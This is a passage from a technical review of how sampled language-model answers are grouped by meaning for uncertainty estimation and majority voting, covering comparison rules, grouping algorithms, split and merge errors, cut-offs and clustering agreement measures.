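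Real embeddings don't have a separate number for each claim. A general sentence encoder (a model that turns sentences into embeddings) tends to place texts close together when they share a topic and style, even if they disagree on the one fact that matters. The typical mistake is therefore a merge error, which puts answers that disagree in the same group.

Comparing many answers takes much less computation with embeddings than with entailment, because the encoder processes each answer only once. Abdaljalil and colleagues report that their method was 60 times faster than existing ones with 200 answers per question. In nearly all their tests, it also detected wrong answers better than semantic entropy based on entailment. However, they labelled an answer as correct only if its embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with that of the reference answer. Using cosine similarity for both the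 method and the labels may have favoured their method.

### A language model as judge

A language model can also compare the answers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), an overview of uncertainty methods, treats this as the main alternative to entailment classifiers and calls it more flexible. With one common prompt, the model reads the question and two answers, then gives one of the same three labels as a classifier.

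The extra flexibility doesn't always improve the results. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* compares several rules with a human annotator, who grouped 100 short responses to each of 131 questions. The table gives the share of response pairs for which each rule matched the annotator's decision to group the two together or keep them apart.

| Comparison rule | Questions with several meanings among the responses | Questions with only one |
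|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 84% | 80% |
| Entailment classifier, without the question | 85% | 89% |
| Cosine similarity, best setting tested | 82% | 80% |

The last column covers questions for which the annotator put all the responses in one group, so every disagreement with the annotator is a split error. The judge made more of these errors than the classifier, which needs far less compute. But these responses were short, and a judge's ability to follow instructions about what counts as the same may matter more for long ones.

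A judge can also process a whole list at once. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), a language model scored each list of five answers by how many agreed. Two human annotators scored 100 of these lists and settled their differences by discussion. The judge gave the same score as the annotators on 66% of the lists and was within one point on 91%. The paper concludes that the judge is a robust substitute for human grouping. That seems reasonable when the score is used as a rough measure of confidence, but less so when the groups are used to choose an answer, because moving one answer out of five can change which group is largest.

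Smaller judges may be stricter. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* compares a 4-billion-parameter judge with a 235-billion-parameter one at matching answers to references. Their accuracy differed by only 1.4% on average, but the smaller model was more conservative in most cases, particularly in rejecting rewordings that were less obvious. If it made the same mistake when comparing sampled answers, it would cause split errors.

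### Testing the rules on difficult pairs

Hoche and colleagues built four sets of answer pairs to show how the borrowed rules fail. All the questions came from Natural Questions, the collection of Google queries.

The first set pairs correct answers with copies in which a language model changed only the key fact. For example, the copy of "The Origin of Species was written by Charles Darwin and published in 1859" replaces Charles Darwin with Alfred Wallace. A general sentence encoder gave these contradictory pairs a mean similarity of 0.91.

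The second set tested a model's internal states, which are the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Some methods use the state at the last token of an answer as its embedding. Hoche and colleagues looked for pairs of correct and incorrect answers with the same last four words, such as "Heath Ledger played the role in the film" and "Jack Nicholson played the role in the film". The mean similarity within pairs was 0.87. They suggest that the shared ending dominates the last token's state and hides the difference at the start.

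The other two sets contained pairs of answers that agree. One paired the shortest correct answer to a question with the longest, and the other paired a correct sentence with the bare name in the reference answer, such as "Paris". An entailment classifier gave the two sets mean scores of only 0.29 and 0.27.

| Pairs | Rule tested | Mean score | Error | Score from the new encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
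| Same sentence, key fact changed | General sentence encoder | 0.91 | Merge | 0.45 |
| Contradictory, same ending | Internal states | 0.87 | Merge | 0.35 |
| Both correct, very different lengths | Entailment classifier | 0.29 | Split | 0.80 |
| Correct sentence and bare name | Entailment classifier | 0.27 | Split | 0.57 |

The last column is for the encoder that Hoche and colleagues trained as a remedy. Each set has 1,000 pairs except the second, which has 491 because few sampled answers met the conditions.

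The general sentence encoder also scored only 0.36 on the pairs of a sentence and a bare name. On average, it rated contradictory answers much more similar than answers that agree. Moving the cut-off can't fix this, because a cut-off low enough to join most matching pairs would also join nearly all the contradictory ones.

These tests show how each rule can fail, but not how often it fails on ordinary answers. Hoche and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs, for example by taking the extremes of length. This helps explain why the classifier scored 0.29 here but was right more than 90% of the time in the earlier checks on short answers. They also report the classifier's scores only for pairs that agree, so we can't tell whether it would have caught the contradictions that the sentence encoder missed.

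### An encoder trained for the task

Unlike a general encoder, the new one processes each answer together with the question and is trained on answers that a language model produced.

To make the training data, Hoche and colleagues sampled ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each of 3,160 Natural Questions. A larger model compared every answer with the reference and labelled it correct or incorrect. They kept the 1,720 questions that had at least two correct answers and one incorrect answer. Each training example consists of two correct answers, *a* and *p*, and an incorrect answer *n* to the same question. The training minimises

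$$L = \max\bigl(0,\ \cos(a,n) - \cos(a,p) + 0.2\bigr)$$

The loss is zero when the similarity between the two correct answers exceeds the similarity between *a* and the incorrect answer by at least 0.2. If these similarities are 0.80 and 0.45, the loss is zero and the encoder stays the same. If they are 0.80 and 0.70, the loss is 0.10 and training adjusts the encoder. Because all three answers are about the same topic, the encoder can reduce the loss only by giving more weight to the part of each answer that responds to the question.

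Hoche and colleagues then replaced the comparison rule in existing uncertainty measures with this encoder. They tested seven measures on each of 18 combinations of model and question set, some with images, for 126 settings in total. For each setting, they calculated AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

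AUROC improved in 120 of the 126 settings. Three of the six exceptions involved a measure that uses the token probabilities of a single answer and doesn't compare answers at all. The mean results for the main measures were as follows:

| Summarising rule | Original comparison rule | New encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| Semantic entropy from group sizes alone | 0.612 | 0.724 |
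| Kernel language entropy, best version (treats scores as links in a network) | 0.682 | 0.756 |
| Spread of the embeddings over different directions, best version | 0.679 | 0.759 |

The best mean rose from 0.68 to 0.76. Changing the comparison rule added 0.07 to 0.12, while the choice of summarising rule mattered by at most 0.07 before the change and 0.04 after it. This supports the argument that the comparison rule was limiting these methods. The new encoder was also about 30 times faster than entailment, taking 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per question instead of 1.1 to 1.2.

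Most of the improvement came from training on incorrect answers to the same question. Under the last summarising rule in the table, the mean AUROC was 0.759 with these answers and 0.705 with incorrect answers from other questions. Without any incorrect answers it was 0.650, below the untrained encoder's 0.679. Including the question helped less, since an encoder trained and tested without it still reached 0.742.

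The size of the improvement may depend on which rule the encoder replaces and on how the models answer. Semantic entropy with an entailment classifier scored only 0.610 in these tests, while *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reports a mean AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy, with mostly different models and questions. The two figures are not directly comparable because, according to *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, the researchers who reported 0.790 judged entailment by prompting GPT-3.5. The answers in their study were also about a sentence long, whereas Hoche and colleagues didn't limit length or form. Free variation in length is what makes entailment split answers that agree, so the new encoder may help less when the prompt keeps answers uniform. Hoche and colleagues also didn't compare the encoder with a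 language model as judge, its most obvious competitor for long answers.

Every training example contains two correct answers and one incorrect one, so the encoder is never trained to tell whether two incorrect answers match, even though the grouping of wrong answers can decide a vote. Hoche and colleagues argue that the encoder learns sameness in general and not just correctness. In their example, it gives a score of 0.98 to two sentences that both name Madrid as the capital of France. But those sentences have almost the same words, and the example doesn't show whether the encoder would separate Madrid from Lyon. The higher AUROC is indirect evidence that the encoder usually separates different wrong answers, since merging them would make a model look confident when it is wrong.

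A related approach trains special summary tokens to detect which answers belong to the majority.

### Do all correct answers mean the same thing?

The training uses correctness as a substitute for sameness of meaning. Hoche and colleagues explicitly assume that all correct responses to a question have the same meaning, whatever their length or wording. This is reasonable for "Who wrote The Origin of Species?", because every correct answer names Darwin. It also helps when correct answers differ in detail. If the model that labels the answers accepts both "1998" and "1 October 1998", the encoder learns to treat them as the same.

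The assumption fails when a question has more than one correct answer. "Name a continent on Earth", an example from *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, has seven correct answers. If the chameleon question were in the training data, the temperature and territory answers could appear as a matching pair, and the encoder would learn to merge them wrongly.

Long answers create a second problem because each label applies to a whole answer. Suppose one answer names communication and temperature, and another names both but adds that chameleons can blend into any background. The first would count as correct, but the second might count as incorrect. Training would then push the two answers apart, as it does with Paris and Madrid, even though they share two claims.

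Merging different correct answers could help when the aim is to predict whether an answer is correct, because variety among correct answers isn't a sign of error. But it is harmful when the aim is to find the most common answer, because the largest group might then contain several explanations, none of which is the most common on its own.

We can't tell from the published results how the encoder would behave on open questions. Hoche and colleagues trained it on factual questions with short reference answers, and all six of their test sets contain the same kind of question. It might still distinguish an explanation based on temperature from one based on territory, since it learned to focus on the part of an answer that responds to the question. Researchers would need to test it on pairs of long explanations labelled by people, including pairs where both explanations are correct but different.

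### Function calls

Some outputs, such as function calls, look like text but have an exact definition of when two are the same. A function call is an instruction that a language model writes for another program to carry out, such as `divide(numerator=19, denominator=53)`. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) tested whether uncertainty measures could detect incorrect calls.

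Ye and colleagues first tried semantic entropy with an entailment classifier on function calls from Qwen2.5-7B. The AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.75 when they grouped only calls with identical text. The classifier also added hours of computing time. They describe this as a diagnostic test on one model and one collection of tasks, so the exact gap may not hold elsewhere, but their explanation is more general. Two calls are equivalent if they run the same functions with the same inputs, and a classifier trained on ordinary sentences has not learned to check this.

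In the division example, a suitable rule has to group `divide(denominator=53, numerator=19)` with the call above, since only the order of the inputs differs, and separate `divide(numerator=53, denominator=19)`, which is a different calculation. All three calls contain the same words, so word overlap can't distinguish them. Exact matching separates the different calculation, but it also splits the two equivalent calls.

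Ye and colleagues solved this by parsing each call into its function and named inputs, then comparing these without regard to the order of the inputs. Averaged over eight models, this beat exact matching on eight of ten task collections, though the gains were small. AUROC on the four main task types combined rose from 0.72 to 0.74. The method works because the format of a function call specifies what each part means, and ordinary explanations have no such format.

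## How do pairwise judgements become groups, and how does the grouping go wrong?

A comparison rule judges two answers at a time. To find the largest group, a program also needs a grouping rule, which turns these judgements into groups. When judgements conflict, as real ones do, different grouping rules can pick different winners from the same judgements. Without conflicts, every sensible grouping rule would give the same result.

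### Semantic entropy

The best-known use of grouping is semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced. After grouping the sampled answers by meaning, the program adds up the probabilities in each group. If *p*(*s* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to answer *s* for question *x*, then the probability of a group *c* and the semantic entropy are

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad \mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x)$$

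For the model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 if the program treats these as three different answers. If it groups the two Paris answers, the entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.33. All entropies in this section use natural logarithms.

When a model's probabilities aren't available, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* replaces *p*(*c* | *x*) with the share of sampled answers in each group, and reports that this works about as well.

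The number of groups is itself a useful predictor of whether a model's answer is wrong. Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question from a model with 30 billion parameters. The answers formed 3.89 groups on average when the model got the question wrong and 1.89 when it got it right. Counting the groups predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy. A grouping rule that creates or removes groups by mistake therefore directly distorts a measure that helps predict errors.

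### Greedy grouping

Kuhn and colleagues form the groups with a greedy algorithm, meaning one that never revisits an earlier decision:

1. The first answer starts a group and becomes its representative.
2. The program compares the next answer with the representative of each existing group, oldest first.
3. The answer joins the first group whose representative it matches. If it matches none, it starts a new group and becomes its representative.
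4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has placed every answer.

Ten answers need only nine comparisons if they all match, and 45 if none do.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines a group as a set in which every pair of answers means the same thing, but its program checks a new answer against only one member. This shortcut is enough if sameness of meaning is transitive, because an answer that matches one member must then match them all.

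Two-way logical entailment is transitive, but a classifier's judgements about it may not be. In an appendix, Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier makes mistakes and sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent, so the groups might depend on the order of the comparisons. They considered this a minor problem because most of the matches they inspected looked clear.

*GCoT-Decoding* (2026) adapts the algorithm to choose a final answer. It compares the answers' embeddings with those of the representatives and adds up the model's confidence in the answers in each group. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) also adapts it, placing the most probable answers first so that the representative is always the most probable member of its group. The result then doesn't depend on the order in which the model produced the answers. But the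 method still assumes that sameness is transitive within a group, as the paper points out.

### Connected components and all-pairs grouping

Two other grouping rules don't depend on representatives. Connected-components grouping links every pair of answers that match, then puts two answers in the same group if a chain of links connects them, even if they don't match each other directly. All-pairs grouping is stricter, since an answer joins a group only if it matches every member.

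Suppose a model gives seven answers to the question of why chameleons change colour:

- **A:** for camouflage
- **B:** for camouflage, and sometimes to communicate
- **C:** to communicate, and sometimes for camouflage
- **D:** to communicate
- **E, F and G:** three ways of saying "to regulate their temperature"

Suppose a comparison rule that tolerates small differences matches answer A with B, B with C, and C with D, and also matches every pair among E, F and G. It rejects all other pairs, including A and D, which name different reasons.

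| Grouping rule | Groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Connected components | ABCD, EFG | ABCD wins by four to three |
| Greedy, in alphabetical order | AB, CD, EFG | EFG wins with three |
| Greedy, starting B, A, C, D | ABC, D, EFG | ABC and EFG tie with three each |
| All pairs must match | AB, CD, EFG, or A, BC, D, EFG | EFG wins with three |

If the program processes the answers in alphabetical order, A becomes the representative of the first group and B joins it. The program then compares C only with A, finds no match and starts a new group, even though C matches B. If B comes first, it becomes the representative, and all three answers end up in one group because A and C both match it.

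The greedy rule's result depends only on which of A, B, C and D comes first. If it is A or D, the four answers split into two pairs and temperature wins. If it is B or C, three of them stay together and there is a tie. If the order is random, each outcome has a probability of one half. The four answers that win under connected components never win outright under the greedy rule.

The right grouping depends on which judgements are wrong. If the comparison rule missed three matches (A–C, A–D and B–D), all four answers belong together. If it instead wrongly accepted B–C, they form two pairs. Gui and Shen (2026), in *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?*, study the same problem in matching database records. One method they analyse chooses the partition that conflicts with the fewest judgements. Here it would choose AB, CD and EFG, which conflicts with one judgement, over ABCD and EFG, which conflicts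 with three.

This choice makes sense if mistakes are independent and equally likely in both directions. It also assumes that a correct partition exists, as it does for database records, which either describe the same thing or don't. With explanations, all three matches may be reasonable because the matched explanations differ only in emphasis or a minor detail. The small differences then add up until A and D give different reasons, and no partition is consistent with every judgement.

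### How split and merge errors change the winner

In the example of 1/√3 and √3/3, a split error let a group of four beat five matching answers. Merge errors can also change the winner. Suppose ten answers form groups of four, three and three. If the program merges the two groups of three, the resulting group of six beats the group of four, although neither of its two meanings had the most votes.

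| Correct groups | Groups found | Correct winner | Winner found | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4 | 3, 2, 4 | The five | The four | Rises from 0.69 to 1.06 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 4, 6 | The four | The merged six | Falls from 1.09 to 0.67 |
| 5, 4 | 4, 5 | The five | The other meaning | Stays at 0.69 |

According to *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), wrong splits make a model look less certain than it is, and wrong merges make it look more certain. In the last row of the table, one of the five answers has moved to the other group. This changes the winner but not the entropy, which depends only on the sizes of the groups.

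Merge errors can also remove the signal entirely. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, tried to predict whether code was correct by sampling several programs and grouping them. An entailment classifier put all the programs in one group for more than 80% of the Python and SQL problems, so the entropy for those problems was zero whether the code was right or wrong.

The number of wrong judgements needed to cause these errors depends on the grouping rule:

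| Grouping rule | To merge two groups of three | To split five into three and two |
|---|---|---|
| Connected components | 1 | 6 |
| Greedy | 3 | 2 |
| All pairs must match | 9 | 1 or 2, depending on how the program builds the groups |

Connected components are prone to wrong merges, because one false match is enough to join two groups. If the comparison rule wrongly matches 5% of pairs that differ, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match among the nine pairs between two groups of three is 37%. All-pairs grouping is prone to wrong splits, because one missed match is enough to break up a group. If the rule misses 5% of true matches, again independently, the chance that it misses at least one of the ten in a group of five is 40%.

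Greedy grouping falls between them, but one wrong judgement about a representative can separate several pairs. If ten answers all mean the same thing and the program wrongly decides that one differs from the representative, it separates that answer from all nine others. Gui and Shen show that if each judgement is wrong with probability *δ*, greedy grouping of *m* equivalent records wrongly separates at most *δ*(*m* − 1)² pairs on average. For ten records and an error rate of 5%, this bound is 4.05 pairs. If the program judged all 45 pairs and left the judgements as they were, an average of 2.25 would be wrong, but the judgements might not form a partition.

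A program can also save comparisons by taking pairs in random order and skipping any pair whose answer follows from earlier judgements, but this can be worse than comparing every answer with one representative first. If the program has already formed groups of three and two, one wrong "different" between them makes it skip the other five comparisons that could have joined them. Gui and Shen simulated both methods on 100 equivalent records with 10% of judgements wrong. The random order wrongly separated 45.8% of pairs, compared with 17.4% for starting with one representative. They also prove that no order of comparisons does better than starting with one representative when there is a single group and errors are rare and independent.

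### Errors are not independent

If a comparison rule judges each of the 45 pairs among ten answers correctly with probability 0.95, and its errors are independent, the probability that it makes no mistakes is

$$0.95^{45} \approx 0.10$$

The rule would need to be right on about 99.8% of pairs to raise this probability to 90%. A program can still find the right winner after some mistakes, but with ten answers there will usually be a few.

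Real errors tend to cluster, so the calculation is only a rough guide. Gui and Shen tested this on Cora, a collection of citation records in which many records describe the same paper. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, wrongly separated 6.6% of 62,423 pairs of matching records. They then moved these errors to random pairs, keeping the number of errors for each paper the same. The table shows how many pairs ended up wrongly separated for each wrong judgement.

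| Order of comparisons | Real errors | Errors moved at random |
|---|---|---|
| One representative first | 1.37 | 1.73 |
| Random | 2.19 | 3.55 |
| Most similar records first | 0.85 | 3.48 |

The real errors did less damage under every order. The difference was largest when the program compared the most similar records first, because the model was wrong on 2.2% of the comparisons that this order relied on, against more than 8% for the other two orders. A calculation that assumed independent errors would not have shown this advantage.

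Errors on sampled answers are also more common for some kinds of answers than others. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* cites checks on short factual questions in which most grouping errors came from putting wordy refusals in separate groups. *Answer Consolidation* (2022) examined pairs that a classifier had wrongly separated. In 57% of the clear cases, the answers expressed the same meaning in different words, and in 24%, matching them required background knowledge. Kuhn and colleagues found that their classifier's accuracy fell from over 92% to 61% at a sampling temperature of 1.5, where many answers were nonsensical combinations of words.

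Clustered errors can be harmless or very damaging, depending on which answers they affect. Suppose five answers have the same meaning, but one is so long that the comparison rule never matches it with the others. The rule makes four wrong judgements, but the group loses only one vote. If all five answers are long and the rule misses every match between them, the group splits into five single answers and can lose to any two short answers that agree.

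Yu and Liu (2026), in *Meaning-Dependent Judge Sensitivity Changes the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*, analyse this second kind of error mathematically. In their model, a judge calls two answers with different meanings "the same" with probability *q*. If both answers have the same meaning *c*, the probability is *q* + Δ*w*(*c*), where Δ measures the judge's overall strength and *w*(*c*) is a weight that depends on the meaning. The weights can differ if, for example, one meaning usually appears in long answers and another in short ones.

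Yu and Liu ask how weak the judge can become, as the number of answers *n* grows, before semantic entropy can no longer be estimated accurately. With three meanings and equal weights, Δ can shrink almost as fast as *n*^(−3/4). For almost all unequal weights, the limit is *n*^(−5/8), so the judge has to be stronger. This holds even if the program knows the weights exactly, and even if the judge recognises every meaning at least as well as a judge with equal weights. Knowing the weights doesn't reveal which meaning a given answer has, so the program can't correct individual judgements. The result concerns very large samples and judges only slightly better than chance. It shows that uneven errors can make the problem harder, but not how much they matter with ten answers and a judge that is right 95% of the time.

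### How often are judgements wrong or intransitive in practice?

The order of the answers can change the greedy groups only if the judgements are intransitive. For computer code, only mistakes by the judge can make them intransitive, because "produces the same outputs for all inputs" is a transitive relation. For explanations such as those about chameleons, the judgements can be intransitive even if each one is reasonable.

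To estimate how often a judge makes mistakes on code, Bouchard and colleagues grouped sampled programs with the greedy algorithm, using Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether two programs would always produce the same outputs. They then ran the programs to check the groups. For Python, 96.1% of groups with more than one program contained only programs with identical outputs, so merge errors were rare. Split errors were more common. Between 10.3% and 17.9% of programs were outside the main group for their outputs, although some of these may differ on inputs that the tests didn't cover. Bouchard and colleagues consider merges more serious because they hide uncertainty, whereas splits only make the system more cautious. That is reasonable for a warning system, but when the aim is to choose an answer, either error can change which answer wins.

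Several studies have directly measured intransitivity in a different judgement, which of two texts is better. A violation here is a cycle in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), which tested judges on summaries, between 33% and 50% of documents had at least one cycle. Most violations came from a small share of documents, typically those whose summaries differed only slightly in quality. For the worst document, 30.4% of sets of three summaries formed a cycle.

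These rates don't carry over directly to judgements of sameness, but ties connect the two kinds of judgement. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites a finding that ties cause 85–90% of transitivity violations. A judge may rate A and B as equally good, and B and C as equally good, but still prefer A to C. Likewise, the differences between neighbouring chameleon answers are too small to notice but add up along the chain. If this is also the main cause of intransitive judgements of sameness, an average rate would be misleading, because most questions would have clear groups and the violations would be concentrated in questions whose answers shade into one another.

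### What recent methods do instead

Some recent methods compare every pair of answers and group together any that are linked by a chain of matches (connected components). The order of the answers then doesn't affect the groups, but one false match can merge two of them. *VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) uses this approach to find models that describe certain images in an unusually uniform way that other models don't share. For each combination of image and prompt, it pools ten answers from each of six models and compares all 1,770 pairs. In 96% of the flagged cases, all the answers from one model were in a single group. A chain of false matches could produce the same pattern, but human reviewers confirmed 137 of the 142 flagged cases. The review didn't cover cases the method failed to flag, so it can't be used to estimate how many were missed.

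A false match can do more harm when the groups affect training. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, train a model to search for useful documents. They sample answers with and without the retrieved documents, form connected components, and reward the model according to

$$r = \ln p(\text{correct group} \mid \text{with documents}) - \ln p(\text{correct group} \mid \text{without documents})$$

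Suppose the correct group has probability 0.2 and a wrong group has 0.4, with or without the documents. The reward should be zero. But if one false match merges the two groups only when the documents are present, the correct group appears to have probability 0.6, and the model receives a reward of ln 3, or about 1.10, for a useless search. Hu and colleagues also reward final answers that exactly match the reference, which should limit the effect of such errors, and their method improved results on several benchmarks.

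Comparing all pairs is often affordable for small samples. In Bouchard and colleagues' tests, each problem had 11 programs, so greedy grouping needed between 10 and 55 calls to the judge, while comparing every pair always needs 55. For Python problems, sampling ten extra programs from GPT-4o cost about $0.036 per problem, and judging them cost between $0.002 and $0.010. With GPT-4o-mini, sampling cost only $0.002 and judging cost up to $0.009, more than four times as much.

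Other methods still save some computation but try to correct early mistakes. *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (2025) first groups identical answers, then extends the groups using embeddings and an entailment classifier. Finally, it reconsiders only the answers whose place is uncertain, whereas an ordinary greedy algorithm never moves an answer after placing it.

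*Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (2024) criticises comparing a new answer with only one member of each group. Its method calculates the probability that the answer belongs to an existing group or starts a new one. It scores each pair by the higher of the two entailment probabilities, so entailment in one direction can be enough. "1 October 1998" could then join "1998", which avoids a split. But an answer that lists camouflage and communication could also join one that lists only camouflage, a merge error if the question asks for a complete list.

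Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, allow an answer to belong partly to several groups. They argue that greedy grouping is sensitive to the order of the answers and forces a strict yes or no on ambiguous pairs. With their method, answer B from the chameleon example could belong 60% to a camouflage group and 40% to a communication group. The program calculates these shares from the similarities between all pairs, so the order doesn't matter. However, it uses the same preset number of groups for every question in a dataset, whether the answers have one meaning or five. Li and Du use the shares to measure uncertainty, not to choose an answer. A program could add up the shares to find the group with the most support, but it would still need a rule for choosing one answer to represent a group whose members only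 partly belong to it.

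## Where should the cut-off lie, and how much depends on it?

Many comparison rules return a similarity score, so someone has to choose a cut-off, the score at which two answers count as the same. They must also choose how many groups to allow, or a rule that sets the number, and how large the largest group must be to count as a consensus. These choices affect one another. A looser cut-off produces fewer, larger groups, so more questions appear to have a consensus.

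### The cut-off for joining answers

Abdaljalil and colleagues use a fixed cut-off with agglomerative clustering, which repeatedly merges the two closest groups until no two are within the cut-off. There are several ways to measure the distance between groups. Single linkage uses the two closest members, which gives the same groups as connected components. Complete linkage uses the two farthest members, so every pair has to match. Abdaljalil and colleagues chose average linkage, a compromise that uses the mean distance over all pairs with one answer from each group.

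We can apply average linkage to the nine chameleon answers, again writing each as three numbers for camouflage, communication and temperature.

| Lowest average similarity for a merge | Group sizes | Largest group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | Camouflage only |
| 0.80 | 3, 3, 2, 1 | Tie between "camouflage only" and a mixed group |
| 0.60 | 4, 3, 2 or 5, 3, 1 | All answers naming temperature, or all naming communication |
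| 0.30 | 6, 3 | All answers naming communication or temperature |
| 0.05 | 9 | All answers |

At 0.60, two possible merges are equally close, and the program's choice between them decides which reason wins.

Abdaljalil and colleagues tested cut-offs from 0.70 to 0.95 with Llama-2-13b on four question sets. Wrong answers became easier to detect as the cut-off rose to 0.95, but on TriviaQA a cut-off above 0.95 made detection worse. A cut-off of 0.95 may have worked well partly because they graded answers with the same encoder and cut-off. They warn that a fixed cut-off could group too many or too few answers together on other data.

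Other studies also grade answers with a cut-off. According to *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Kuhn and colleagues accepted an answer if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with the reference, was above 0.3. *Cleanse* (Joo and Cho, 2025) required a score above 0.7. The best cut-off for joining answers under one grading standard may not be the best under the other.

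The exact cut-off sometimes matters less. *Effective Performance Measurement* (2026) grouped performance indicators that three language models had extracted from companies' calls with investors. It tried cut-offs from 0.75 to 0.90 and reported little effect on the final groups. Each model's share of the results had a standard deviation of less than 0.7 percentage points across the settings. The total number of extractions was less stable, averaging 1,355 with a standard deviation of 193. Performance indicators are also usually short phrases, which leave less room for partial agreement than explanations do.

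Even when people score the pairs, someone still has to choose a cut-off. On the scale in *GENIE*, joining pairs that score at least 3 (the same general idea) would give larger groups than joining only pairs that score 4 (interchangeable), and both rules would be consistent with the human scores.

### Choosing the number of groups

Some algorithms, such as k-means, need the number of groups in advance. Ontalvilla and colleagues instead let the program choose it with the silhouette score, which rewards groups that are compact and far apart. For each answer, *a* is its mean distance to the other members of its group, and *b* is its mean distance to the members of the nearest other group. The answer's score is

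$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The score ranges from −1 to 1, and an answer alone in its group gets 0 by convention. The program runs the full sequence of merges, averages the scores at each stage, and keeps the grouping with the highest average.

For the chameleon answers, the average is 0.778 with five groups, 0.771 with four, 0.773 with three (sizes 4, 3 and 2) and 0.711 with two. The program would choose five groups, and "camouflage only" would win. But the three-group version, in which temperature wins, scores only 0.005 lower, so a slightly different encoder could reverse the result.

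Real outputs may be less clearly separated. *Semantic Self-Consistency* (2024) reports an average silhouette score of 0.41 for model outputs grouped with k-means and describes the separation as moderate. By a common rule of thumb, scores above 0.5 indicate reasonable separation and scores above 0.7 indicate strong separation.

The silhouette score also can't detect complete agreement. According to its documentation, scikit-learn's *silhouette_score*, a standard implementation, requires at least two groups and at most one fewer than the number of answers. If ten answers all say the same thing, a program that relies on the score alone must still divide them. This does little harm when the aim is to choose an answer, as it was for Ontalvilla and colleagues, because every group contains the same answer. But if the program made two groups of five, a confidence measure could fall from 100% to 50%.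 A separate rule could keep very similar answers together, but it would need its own cut-off.

### Density-based clustering and a comparison with human groups

DBSCAN, a density-based clustering algorithm, doesn't need the number of groups in advance, but the user must set a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. An answer with enough neighbours within the radius is a core point. Core points within the radius of each other join the same group, along with their other neighbours, and any remaining answers are outliers. Like connected components, DBSCAN can link very different answers through a chain of intermediate ones, and a wider radius makes this more likely.

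*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* also tested DBSCAN against its annotator's groupings of 100 answers to each of 131 questions, using three measures of agreement.

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs on which the program and the annotator make the same decision. The Fowlkes–Mallows index leaves out the pairs that both keep apart:

$$\mathrm{FMI} = \frac{TP}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)}}$$

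*TP* is the number of pairs that both join, *FP* the number that only the program joins, and *FN* the number that only the annotator joins. Normalised mutual information measures how much an answer's group in one grouping tells us about its group in the other. A common version is

$$\mathrm{NMI} = \frac{2\,I(U;V)}{H(U)+H(V)}$$

*U* and *V* are the two groupings, *I* is the information they share, and *H* is the entropy of each. All three measures equal 1 when the groupings are identical. The results for questions whose answers had several meanings were as follows:

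| Method | Fowlkes–Mallows index | Normalised mutual information | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, language model as judge | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Entailment, classifier without the question | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.075 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
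| HDBSCAN (no fixed radius) | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.69 |

Widening DBSCAN's radius from 0.05 to 0.15 cuts normalised mutual information from 0.71 to 0.27, but the Fowlkes–Mallows index peaks at 0.075 and falls much less. The best method also depends on the measure. DBSCAN with a radius of 0.075 has the highest Fowlkes–Mallows index, the language model has the highest normalised mutual information, and the classifier has the highest pairwise agreement. HDBSCAN, which adapts to the density of the answers, does worse on all three measures than DBSCAN with a radius of 0.10 or less.

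The measures differ because they penalise merge and split errors differently. Suppose 90 of 100 answers have one meaning and ten have another. A program could put all 100 in one group, or it could split the 90 into two groups of 45 and group the other ten correctly.

| Program's groups | Fowlkes–Mallows index | Normalised mutual information | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.82 |
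| 45, 45, 10 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The single group does better than the three groups on the two measures based on pairs, because most pairs belong together. But it has no mutual information with the correct grouping, because it doesn't distinguish between any of the answers. Someone tuning a cut-off would therefore prefer the single group or the three groups depending on the measure.

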